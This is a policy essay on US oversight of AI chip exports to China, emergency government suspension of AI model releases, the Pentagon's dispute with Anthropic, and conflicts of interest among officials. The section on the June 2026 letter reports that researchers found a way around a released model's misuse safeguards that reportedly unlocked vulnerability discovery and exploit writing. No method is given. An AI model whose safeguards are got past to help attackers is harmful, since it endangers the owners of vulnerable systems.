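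Four buyers that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips. Freedom Bunker's account omits the listing dates, which Eastland and Ford give in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Tencent, with 150,000 chips, had been on the list since January 2025. Alibaba, Baidu and BYD appeared on it briefly in February 2026 and again in June, after BIS had approved their licences. So Tencent's approval is the hardest to explain, especially since the Defense Department was among the reviewers.

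A flat limit, rather than careful screening, could explain part of the 26 per cent. According to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), no approved customer could buy more than 75,000 chips. BIS approved that number for Alibaba, which had asked for about 950,000. Tencent and its subsidiaries together received 150,000, perhaps because officials counted them separately. Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for.

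Officials also appear to have missed problems. Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that every application described the risk of diversion as low. Many of Nvidia's applications named companies that might install the equipment, but journalists who visited the offices of two of these companies in China found the rooms empty.

Far fewer chips arrived than BIS approved. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, none had reached the approved buyers by mid-May, and in July Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that this figure covers a family of chips, not just the H200.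 It also reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, while several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China but did not explain why.

Beijing therefore limited these sales at least as much as the American licensing system did, so the small number of deliveries is weak evidence of how well the American review worked.

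### Direction or bargaining

Supporters of the H200 decision see it as a president setting policy. The licensing order already leaves contested cases to him, so the departments were not entitled to the final decision. Sacks argued that selling older chips would discourage Huawei and other Chinese firms from catching up, and Kessler defended controlled sales as good for American technology. In December 2025, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, also described "a very specific strategy" that Kessler had explained to him privately, according to Fox News' *Trump's green light for Nvidia sales to China sparks alarm*, though Mast soon became a critic of the sales.

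Leading Democrats say a deal bypassed the review. In a letter reported in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*, Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren told Kessler that the president was directing him to approve licences that conflicted with the 2018 law, whose stated policy is to restrict exports that would significantly help another country's military. After Teter testified, Meeks said the president had personally negotiated the government's share with Huang. In The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, Meeks says that Teter had warned that Nvidia could not lawfully just hand over its profits, and that the administration then devised a 25 per cent tariff instead.

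The chips enter the United States before going to China so that the government can charge an import tariff on them. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 law forbids fees for processing a licence application. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal object that the tariff power exists to deal with imports that threaten national security, according to UA.News' *US Democrats investigate Nvidia H200 chip sales to China*.

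Trump had the authority to approve H200 sales even if every department had objected, which is a good defence of that decision but a weaker one of the payment. Security reviewers assess whether a buyer will misuse the chips, and the government's share of the price doesn't affect that risk. If the 25 per cent tariff applied to the full amount, $2.4 billion of quarterly sales would bring in about $600 million, which gives the government a financial reason to approve more. This doesn't prove that the administration traded security for money, since the officials who favoured the sales also had a strategic argument.

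Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that Trump approved new curbs on Nvidia's China business three times and that Lutnick stalled them, which is another difficulty for the presidential reading. If their sources are right, Commerce moved more slowly when the president wanted limits than when he wanted sales. Commerce did issue new rules on 16 November, five days after the report. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), the rules bar advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely.

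### Changing the rule instead of the licence

The deadlines and appeals in the 1995 order apply to licence applications, but not to the rules reviewers use to judge them. An administration that expects a dispute over many licences can therefore change those rules, as Commerce did in January 2026. After that change, State could still object to a particular buyer, but it could no longer rely on a presumption of denial.

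The AI Diffusion Rule shows how quickly Commerce can abandon a whole system of export controls. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025 to govern chip exports worldwide. It sorted countries into three groups and capped the computing power that most of them could import. On 13 May, two days before firms had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime. Commerce argued that the rule was burdensome and had insulted friendly countries by treating them as second-class. Those objections are serious, but they don't explain why the rule wasn't replaced. In July 2026, Warren complained in a release from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that BIS had still not issued a replacement.

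Without a general rule, officials negotiated large exports individually. Tom's Hardware reports that licences for chips going to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia required dollar-for-dollar investment in the United States. Such terms may suit both governments, but each deal takes time from a licensing staff that has shrunk by about a fifth.

### Safeguards for the procedure

A department that recommends denial has to give written reasons, but one that recommends approval does not. Requiring reasons for approvals too would be an easy improvement. In Tencent's case, an official would have had to write down why a company on the Pentagon's list should receive 150,000 chips. The file should also record each department's recommendation, any votes in the higher committees, and every day the review clock was paused. Even if these records stayed secret at first, congressional committees could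 use them to learn whether Commerce had overruled an objection or never received one.

Published criteria would help both exporters and reviewers. The January rule stated its main conditions, but the limit of 75,000 chips per customer became known through unnamed sources. Firms can design products around precise criteria, as Nvidia did with the H20, so officials could publish the questions they ask about buyers and keep some discretion in judging the chips. If officials want comments on draft conditions, they should ask for them publicly. Nvidia and its Chinese customers commented on the H200 conditions, but independent security specialists had no opportunity to do so.

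Congress already gets 30 days' notice before Commerce licenses certain sensitive exports to Iran, North Korea and Syria. Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would extend advance notice to AI chips for China and other adversaries, and would let Congress block a licence by joint resolution. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that his committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. Sacks endorsed the complaint that it would handicap the president's strategy towards China. The power to block is weaker than he suggests, because the president can veto a joint resolution and an override requires two-thirds of both houses. The notice may matter more. In December 2025 Warren and Meeks asked Commerce to disclose each H200 approval within 48 hours, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). The public did not see the figures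 until 192 days after the date they applied to.

The cleanest limit would be a ban on any payment, investment or gift offered in return for a licence, worded to cover a tariff that exists only because the chips pass through the United States. If Congress wants revenue from chip exports, it could find a lawful charge, set the rate itself and apply it equally to every seller, so that no applicant could bargain over it. The money should go to the general budget and not to BIS, so that the bureau doesn't come to depend on the sales it judges.

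## Setting the terms on which one official may stop a release

The procedure for chips starts when a company applies for a licence. With an is-informed letter, such as the one on Nvidia's H20, Commerce acts first, and the company must stop until it has a licence. The 1995 order covers only licence applications, so it gives State, Defense and Energy no vote on whether Commerce sends such a letter. In June 2026, a single letter took two AI models offline around the world within hours.

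### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two share most of their technology. The public got only Fable 5, which had extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, while Mythos 5 went to trusted partners.

A US company then warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, carried by Mondaq (2026), cites reports that the method gave access to the model's full hacking skills, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) identifies the company as Amazon, whose chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly alerted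 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. This account is third-hand, since News Anyway relies on Forbes, which relied on the Wall Street Journal and Semafor. Officials may also have had a second warning that same week, when a team leader at UK AISI reportedly spoke of "substantial progress" towards a method that would defeat the safeguards generally.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter on Friday 12 June, and Anthropic received it at 5:21 pm. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes its main sentence, which required a licence "until further notice" before Anthropic gave either model to any foreign national anywhere. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. US export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company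 could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. National Law Review (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Lutnick cited two legal powers but did not explain why he needed them. The 2018 export control law lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. BIS's regulations let the bureau demand a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

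Mayer Brown's lawyers doubt that these powers extend that far. Commerce had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology, as opposed to its source code or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS didn't already have it. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, while the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

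Lutnick alone signed the letter, but he may not have made the decision. Transformer describes it as the result of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick apparently had less influence. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before, but its findings had little effect on the outcome.

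### Eighteen days

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. The company could also have applied for a licence, but the application would have gone through the same procedure as one for a chip export. If BIS had registered it that Monday and everyone had used all the time allowed, the case could have reached the president as late as 13 September. Negotiation was faster, partly because, according to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

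On 26 June Lutnick signed a second letter, which let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. These were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The permission also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Mayer Brown puts this letter one week after the first, but it came two weeks after. The restriction on Fable 5, the version most people used, stayed in place. Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after a review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). News Anyway had reported on 24 June that Fable 5 was already back with nationality checks, which does not fit the second letter or the later lifting of restrictions.

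A customer, not Anthropic, challenged the order in court. Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for drafting legal documents and has some Canadian developers working from Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers, and asked the court to cancel the directive and block it in the meantime. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". Anthropic said it was grateful to the administration for working on a solution.

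A week later, Commerce had lifted the restriction, so Legion had what it wanted without a judgment. It is unclear whether the court has since ruled on the letter's legality. US judges often dismiss a case once the disputed order is gone, except when the order was short and the government is likely to repeat it. A government can therefore stop a model for two or three weeks and withdraw the order without a court ever ruling on whether it was lawful. Anthropic's restraint is understandable, since it needed Commerce's goodwill to get its models back. Any right of appeal should therefore extend to customers.

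### Speed and proportion

The administration did not publish its reasons, but it is easy to make a case for acting that Friday. Fable 5 had been public for three days. If the method worked as reported, attackers could have used it all weekend, and nobody can take back what an attacker has learned about a software flaw. Officials also had few tools. The order of 2 June made testing voluntary, and no statute let an official suspend a model directly, so Commerce used a law written for exports.

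Anthropic set out its objections the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, and none had found a method that broadly defeated them. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant, so recalling a model for every narrow weakness would halt all new releases. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute.

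Mayer Brown relays a report of unknown flaws and working attack code, while Anthropic describes known flaws that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Anthropic had strong reason to play the problem down and may not have seen all the evidence. CAISI could have settled the disagreement by giving both models the same tasks, but the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments that month, so outsiders have no official comparison. The lifting of the restriction on 30 June doesn't show which account was right, because Anthropic may have strengthened the safeguards or Commerce may have decided that the weakness was minor.

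The letter was poorly suited to the danger, whatever the test would have shown. An American criminal could exploit a weak safeguard as easily as a foreign one, and Legion's Canadian engineers posed no obvious threat. An order to block the risky functions for everyone would have been safer and less disruptive.

### A request instead of an order

On the day of the second letter, OpenAI announced a staged release of GPT-5.6. According to Mondaq, OpenAI had shown officials what its models could do and then, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected to widen access within weeks. Transformer reports that the administration delayed GPT-5.6 and then approved it, and that CAISI again played only a marginal role.

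This did much less damage than the June letter. Nobody had built a product on GPT-5.6 yet, so no customer lost a tool overnight, and the partners could look for problems while few people had access. But the government made the request two weeks after it had forced a competitor's models offline, so OpenAI could hardly treat it as optional. Because OpenAI agreed to a request, it also had no order to challenge in court, where a judge could have asked which statute supported it. Customers waiting for the model had even less recourse.

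### The Pentagon's designation

The law on excluding suppliers contains more safeguards than an is-informed letter, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much protection these give in practice. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million and refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Hegseth issued the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 19 March.

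Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) lists her three grounds: the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, had given it no hearing beforehand, and had exceeded its powers. The only justification on file was a four-page memo, written after two of the three contested actions. It assumed that Anthropic could still access its models after delivering them, a claim the government later abandoned. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) quotes her finding that the company could have "readily dispelled" this misunderstanding if anyone had asked.

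In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, refusing in April to suspend the designation. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict. On 25 September a panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the statute in the California case requires an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers any person who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that building limits into Claude counted as manipulation, even if the motives were good. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that this would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforces lawful limits it dislikes.

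The different statutes explain most of the conflict between the rulings. But Lin also found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the Washington majority found no causal link. They also differ on whether a hearing would have mattered. The statute in the Washington case provides for notice and a chance to respond, which Anthropic says Hegseth skipped. According to the company's rehearing petition, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority called the procedural shortfalls harmless because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse the rehearing. The court had not decided two days later, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit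 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to grant the rehearing.

A law on stopping releases should state that an order lapses if the official skips the required hearing. Otherwise, the requirement has little effect. A court ruling can also come too late to make much difference. A government lawyer quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label* said the Pentagon planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September. The Washington ruling came five days before that date, so even a victory there would have changed little.

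### One signature or several

A single official can act quickly and can't later blame a committee. The FRONTIER Act would rely on this by giving the Commerce Secretary the power to suspend a model. But no one person was responsible for the June letter, even though only one signed it. If Transformer's sources are right, people who did not sign had more influence than the man who did, and none of them had to record an opinion. Requiring a second signature would have made at least one of them answer for the decision.

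Requiring both signatures at the start would delay a stop, and one absent or reluctant official could leave a dangerous model online. A better rule would let one official stop a model for three days and require a second official's signature for anything longer. At the invented error rates used earlier for two testers with separate evidence, 10 per cent of safe models would go offline for three days but only 1 per cent for longer.

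But the second official would also release some dangerous models. The first official stops 80 per cent of them, but both would stop only 64 per cent. If a panel with the same error rates settled the disagreements, about 77 per cent of dangerous models would stay offline, as would about 2 per cent of safe ones. The second official should come from outside the first one's department, since an official who reports to the Commerce Secretary is unlikely to overrule the secretary.

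### A single head or a commission

Congress used to prefer commissions for decisions it wanted to keep outside the president's control. Commissioners served fixed terms, and the president could dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this limit on dismissal in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

On 29 June 2026, the day before Commerce lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, the Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended that arrangement for most agencies. President Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without claiming that they had done anything wrong, and the Court ruled for him six to three. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's reasoning that the FTC exercises executive power and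 "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive". National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) adds that the old precedent survives only for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power".

According to HR Dive, the Court limited the president's power to remove Federal Reserve governors in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, partly because of the long tradition of independent monetary policy. Decisions about AI releases have no such tradition. A commission that could order a developer to withdraw a model would almost certainly be exercising executive power, so the president could dismiss its members at will. A body that only tests models and publishes the results has a better claim to the remaining exception, but the Court hasn't decided such a case.

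The ruling's defenders can argue that voters elect the president, not the commissioners, and that somebody should answer to voters for a decision as large as withdrawing a model. *A President Unbound* objects that the ruling gives presidents more unchecked power. Dismissals were already affecting existing agencies before the judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* notes that members of at least eight independent agencies had sued over their removal, and the dismissals left the FTC with two commissioners, both Republicans.

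A commission still has some advantages over a single head. *Slaughter* concerned dismissal, so Congress can presumably still require several people to vote and record their reasons. A president who wants a different result has to remove members publicly. But a commission is slow to convene, and dismissals can leave it with too few members to act. I would give the first decision to a single head and any extension to a small panel, though I wouldn't count on the panel to defy a president. A quick appeal to a court is more valuable than it was before the judgment, because federal judges have life tenure.

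### The terms of the order

With written criteria, developers know what to avoid and testers know what to look for. The criteria should describe the danger, such as a model that lets an unskilled user break into hospital networks, and the evidence an official needs to stop a release. Anthropic's defence also raises the question of whether the model gives attackers anything they can't already get elsewhere. If it doesn't, stopping it achieves little. But if officials compare each model only with the latest competitor, danger can grow in small steps without any release failing the test, so they also need a fixed limit that no model may exceed.

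Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead set common criteria through its holding category for newly controlled items, by publishing technical thresholds there that apply to every developer. Such a rule would treat competitors equally. It would be less useful against a weakness nobody predicted, so an emergency power should remain alongside it.

Officials object to giving reasons because an explanation of a weakness can help attackers use it. They can reduce that risk by sending the evidence to the developer in confidence and publishing a summary after the repair. The reasons should reach the developer within a day, because an explanation written later may only defend what officials have already done. The Pentagon's memo came within days, but after two of the three actions that Lin reviewed. A short deadline also helps the government, because the developer can't repair the weakness until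 it knows what it is.

The law should also list measures in order of severity: closer monitoring, blocking particular functions, limiting access to verified customers, and finally full withdrawal. An official who skips a step should have to explain why. A general requirement to use the least intrusive measure isn't enough. The Pentagon's statute has one, and the Washington court still accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a system-by-system review of how the Pentagon used Claude.

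The milder measures also have to work technically. The June letter allowed Americans to keep using the models, but Anthropic had no way to restrict access by nationality, so the partial ban became a total one. Developers should build and test such controls before release, so that an official knows which ones exist.

An expiry date puts the burden on the official who wants to keep the order in place. Under a letter that lasts "until further notice", Commerce could keep the models offline by doing nothing. Officials may still renew orders out of habit, or a developer may stall until the deadline passes. Both are harder if renewal requires new evidence and the countdown pauses while a developer withholds access.

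The case for a fast appeal is that most harm to customers happens in the first weeks. But judges are reluctant to overrule a security official on technical evidence at that stage, as the refusal in April showed. A panel with security clearances and access to testers could examine the evidence first, and a court could then review the panel's written decision.

### The June case with deadlines

An emergency procedure combining these terms could let one official stop a release immediately. A second official, from another department, would have to confirm the order within 72 hours, after hearing from the developer and from testers at CAISI and the NSA. If the second official refused, the model would return under closer monitoring, and the first could take the dispute to a panel of three. The panel would also hear appeals from the developer and its customers. Every order would expire after 14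 days unless the panel renewed it.

| Deadline | Required step | Date in June 2026 | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | One official orders a measure from the list | Friday 12 June | Lutnick required a licence until further notice |
| 24 hours | Anthropic gets written reasons and the evidence | Saturday 13 June | Anthropic had reported only verbal evidence |
| 72 hours | Testers report; a second official confirms or refuses | Monday 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials |
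| 7 days | The panel rules on disputes and appeals | Friday 19 June | Both models were still offline |
| 14 days | A court rules on any request to suspend the order, which expires unless renewed | Friday 26 June | Commerce reopened Mythos 5 to some partners |

If the testers had agreed with Anthropic, Fable 5 would have been back on Monday evening, after 3 days instead of 18. If they had found a serious weakness, the second official would have confirmed the order, and Fable 5 might still have been offline for 18 days. Even then, the panel could have let the defenders of critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 from 19 June, a week earlier than they did. Legion could have appealed in the first week, and Commerce would have needed the panel's consent to keep Fable 5 offline from 26 to 30 June.

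Waiting for the second signature would have been a mistake if the warning was credible. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so waiting until Monday would have doubled the time attackers had. Suppose, using invented figures, that a day offline costs users $20 million and a day online causes $1 billion of damage if the weakness is as bad as officials fear. Stopping the model is then worthwhile if the chance that they are right is above 2 per cent. At 10 per cent, leaving it online for three more days causes $300 million in expected damage and saves users only $60 million.

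The same calculation shows why the order should not continue automatically. If the tests lowered the chance of damage to 1 per cent by Monday, keeping the model offline for 15 more days would cost users $300 million and prevent only $150 million of expected damage. At 5 per cent, the extension would prevent $750 million, so the official should renew the order.

The 72-hour deadline is the hardest to meet, because in this case it falls on a weekend and CAISI's staff is small. CAISI seems to have already tested the model that week, so it would not have started from nothing. With an unfamiliar model, testers might spend the first day just getting access, so developers should have to arrange that access before release.

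## Limiting the influence of officials and advisers with a stake in the industry

Requiring a second official to sign an order to stop a release is a weak safeguard if that official owns shares in the developer or its closest competitor. Whoever designs such an order therefore has to decide who may sign it and how to handle the signers' advisers.

An investment is the plainest kind of stake, because the decision can make the official richer or poorer. Officials who used to work in the industry may still have friends there, share its habits of thought or hold a grudge. Those who hope to work in it later have a reason not to annoy people who might hire them. Someone with no government post who can reach the president by phone may affect a decision as much as a cabinet secretary does, without disclosing any investments.

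### The American rules

The main US rule, section 208 of the federal criminal code (18 U.S.C. 208), makes it a crime for officials to work "personally and substantially" on a matter that affects their own finances. The financial interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner or a company the official is negotiating with for a job count as the official's own.

Suppose an adviser with $2 million of shares in a chipmaker joins the Commerce Department as it starts drafting an export rule for AI chips. Ethics lawyers first check whether the rule is a "particular matter", which includes a licence for one company or a rule aimed at one industry, but not a debate about economic policy in general. They then check whether the rule would have a direct and predictable effect on the adviser's finances. A rule that opens or closes the Chinese market would, so the adviser can't work on it while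 holding the shares.

The simplest remedy is recusal, in which an official with a stake in a matter leaves it to someone else. This works well if chip exports are a small part of the official's job, but if they are most of it, the department can't use the expertise it hired the official for.

The adviser could sell the shares instead. A sale can bring a large tax bill, so the Office of Government Ethics can give ordinary officials a certificate that postpones the tax if they put the money into government bonds or diversified funds.

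Finally, whoever appointed the adviser can grant a waiver by deciding, in writing and in advance, that the interest is "not so substantial" that it would probably affect the adviser's work. Under the ethics regulations, the decision-maker should consider both the dollar value of the holding and its share of the adviser's wealth. Members of advisory committees can receive a different waiver if the government's need for them outweighs the conflict.

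A milder rule covers former employers. For a year after leaving a company, officials should normally stay out of matters in which it is a party, but their agency can let them take part. The rule doesn't stop them from working on policy for the whole industry. After leaving government, officials may never represent a company on a specific case they handled themselves, and senior ones may not lobby their old department for a year, but they can still work for the company behind the scenes.

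Special government employees are temporary staff, paid or unpaid, whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in any 365. They can keep their outside jobs. Section 208 still applies to them, but they can't get the certificate that postpones tax on the sale of conflicting assets, so selling costs them more than it costs permanent officials. They can work more than 130 days without losing their status, because it depends on the agency's honest estimate at the start.

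Informal advisers fall outside these rules, and section 208 doesn't bind the president either. In a 1977 opinion, the Justice Department concluded that a friend who advised the president almost daily did not become a government employee through private conversations. But he had also called and led meetings of officials on a particular policy, and the department's lawyers thought he should become a special government employee for that work. Whether the rules apply therefore depends on what an adviser does, and they don't cover one who only gives advice by phone.

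### David Sacks's investments

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in early 2025. He served as an unpaid special government employee and kept his role at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. He left the adviser post in late March 2026 and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. As Horizon notes, the investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's Jensen Huang also sit on the council.

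Sacks sold some holdings and received waivers for others. Michigan Public (2025) reports that he gave up stakes in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, but that he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. A New York Times investigation, *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), adds that White House lawyers called his remaining investments "not so substantial" as to influence his work.

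The cryptocurrency waiver, dated 5 March 2025, covers "particular matters of general applicability", according to The Lever. The quoted wording let Sacks work on rules for the whole industry, but it doesn't cover a decision about a single company in which he held a stake. The president's own lawyer, David Warrington, granted the waiver a month after Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Government Ethics.

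Kathleen Clark, a specialist in government ethics, told Michigan Public that these were "sham ethics waivers" without rigorous analysis behind them. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, critics in Congress complained that Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public, so outsiders could not check the waiver's facts. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of assets. His spokeswoman told the New York Times that he had followed the rules and that the job had cost him money.

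Both sides can be right, because the waiver test favours the rich. Suppose an adviser worth $1 billion holds $10 million in AI companies, and a civil servant worth $200,000 holds $40,000 in the same companies. If a decision raises the companies' value by a fifth, the adviser gains $2 million and the civil servant $8,000. But the adviser's holding is only 1 per cent of their wealth, while the civil servant's is 20 per cent, so a lawyer who looks mostly at proportions would waive the larger conflict. Start-up shares make this worse, because a holding may grow to a hundred times its present value. A fixed dollar limit on the holdings eligible for a waiver, along with publication of those holdings, would fix most of the problem.

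The 130-day limit caused a separate dispute. In September 2025, eight members of Congress asked Sacks how many days he had worked, according to *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Someone who worked five days a week from the inauguration would have reached 130 days in late July, but an adviser who averaged almost four days a week would still have been within the limit when the letter was sent. The limit has little effect unless the number of days worked is published, and even an adviser who complies can do a great deal in 130 days.

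An official can also benefit without deciding anything. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* (Loizos, 2025) reports that when the AI start-up Vultron announced it had raised $22 million, it named Craft Ventures as an investor and pointed out that the firm's co-founder was the White House AI adviser. Selling individual shares would not have prevented this, but leaving Craft Ventures might have.

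None of this proves that Sacks changed a policy to make money. He had argued against regulation on principle, and many people without investments in the industry agree with him. Conflict-of-interest rules exist because outsiders usually can't tell whether an official is acting on principle or for profit.

### Collin Burns's former employer

Collin Burns apparently lost his job as head of CAISI because of his tie to one developer. The Commerce Department had chosen Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, in April 2026. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company, which was then fighting the Pentagon in court.

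The Commerce Department described Burns's departure more gently. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Mitchell's sources said it had picked Chris Fall while Burns was still completing his entry paperwork. This account is consistent with Burns being removed after four days, but it doesn't give the reason.

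A reasonable objection to Burns was that he might have had to stay out of CAISI's most important case. CAISI deals with only a few developers, and its most urgent case that month was Anthropic's Mythos. If Burns had left Anthropic within the past year, he would normally have been barred from any test of its models. A deputy could have handled those tests, but the director's absence would still have been a real handicap.

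Removing him still looks excessive if the worry was a conflict of interest. The reported objection was to his past job, not to anything he still owned, and the usual remedy was recusal. CAISI employs Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, as its head of AI safety, so having worked for a developer did not automatically disqualify someone. The same White House had let Sacks keep hundreds of investments while he advised on rules for the industry.

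A testing director judges individual companies, while an adviser mostly deals with general policy. That difference could justify stricter rules for the director, but not a rule that officials apply only to a company they are quarrelling with. A blanket policy, written before anyone is nominated, would make such selective use harder. It would specify how long a developer's former employee must stay out of its cases, who takes over those cases, and which shares the former employee must sell.

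### What officials do for future employers

Section 208 applies once an official starts negotiating for a job, but an official may want to please a possible employer years before that. Two studies of US agencies reached different conclusions about how the prospect of a future job affects officials' work.

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied patent examiners, many of whom later join the law firms that file patent applications. They compared each examiner's grant rate for the firm that later hired them with the same examiner's grant rate for other firms, and with other examiners' grant rates for that firm. Examiners granted roughly 13 to 18 per cent more patents to their future employers.

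Examiners also extended much of this leniency to other firms that might have hired them, and they were most lenient when firms were recruiting. The patents involved attracted fewer later citations, which suggests they were of lower quality. This is evidence against the explanation that examiners just understood their future employers' applications better, since better understanding should not have led them to grant worse patents.

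Ed deHaan and three co-authors found mostly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), they traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant.

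One study found that lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had been tougher while in government. This is probably because pursuing a case aggressively demonstrates a lawyer's skill. In parts of the sample, the study also found weaker evidence that lawyers sought favour with future employers. It couldn't fully rule out that the SEC gave its best lawyers the strongest cases, and that law firms then hired them because they were good.

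The difference may arise because a law firm that applies for patents can see and benefit directly from an examiner's leniency, while a firm that defends companies in court looks for lawyers who have won there. AI testers currently resemble the SEC lawyers. Developers hire people who are good at breaking models, so finding a serious flaw improves a tester's chance of a job. If a test result could block a release, the same tester could help a developer greatly by overlooking a flaw, and would be more like a patent examiner. The rules on later jobs should therefore become stricter when testers gain the power to stop releases.

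A paid waiting period would be affordable. If six CAISI employees left each year and the government paid each of them $100,000 to wait six months before joining a developer they had recently tested, the total would be $600,000, or about 4 per cent of a $15 million budget. The harder problem is that some good candidates would turn down a job at CAISI because of the wait.

### The price of strict divestment

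Defenders of waivers argue that the best AI experts own AI shares, so a government that insists on divestment will end up with people who know less. The problem is more serious in AI than in most fields because AI developers pay employees partly in shares, which employees of private companies often can't sell freely. Those who leave early may also lose unvested shares.

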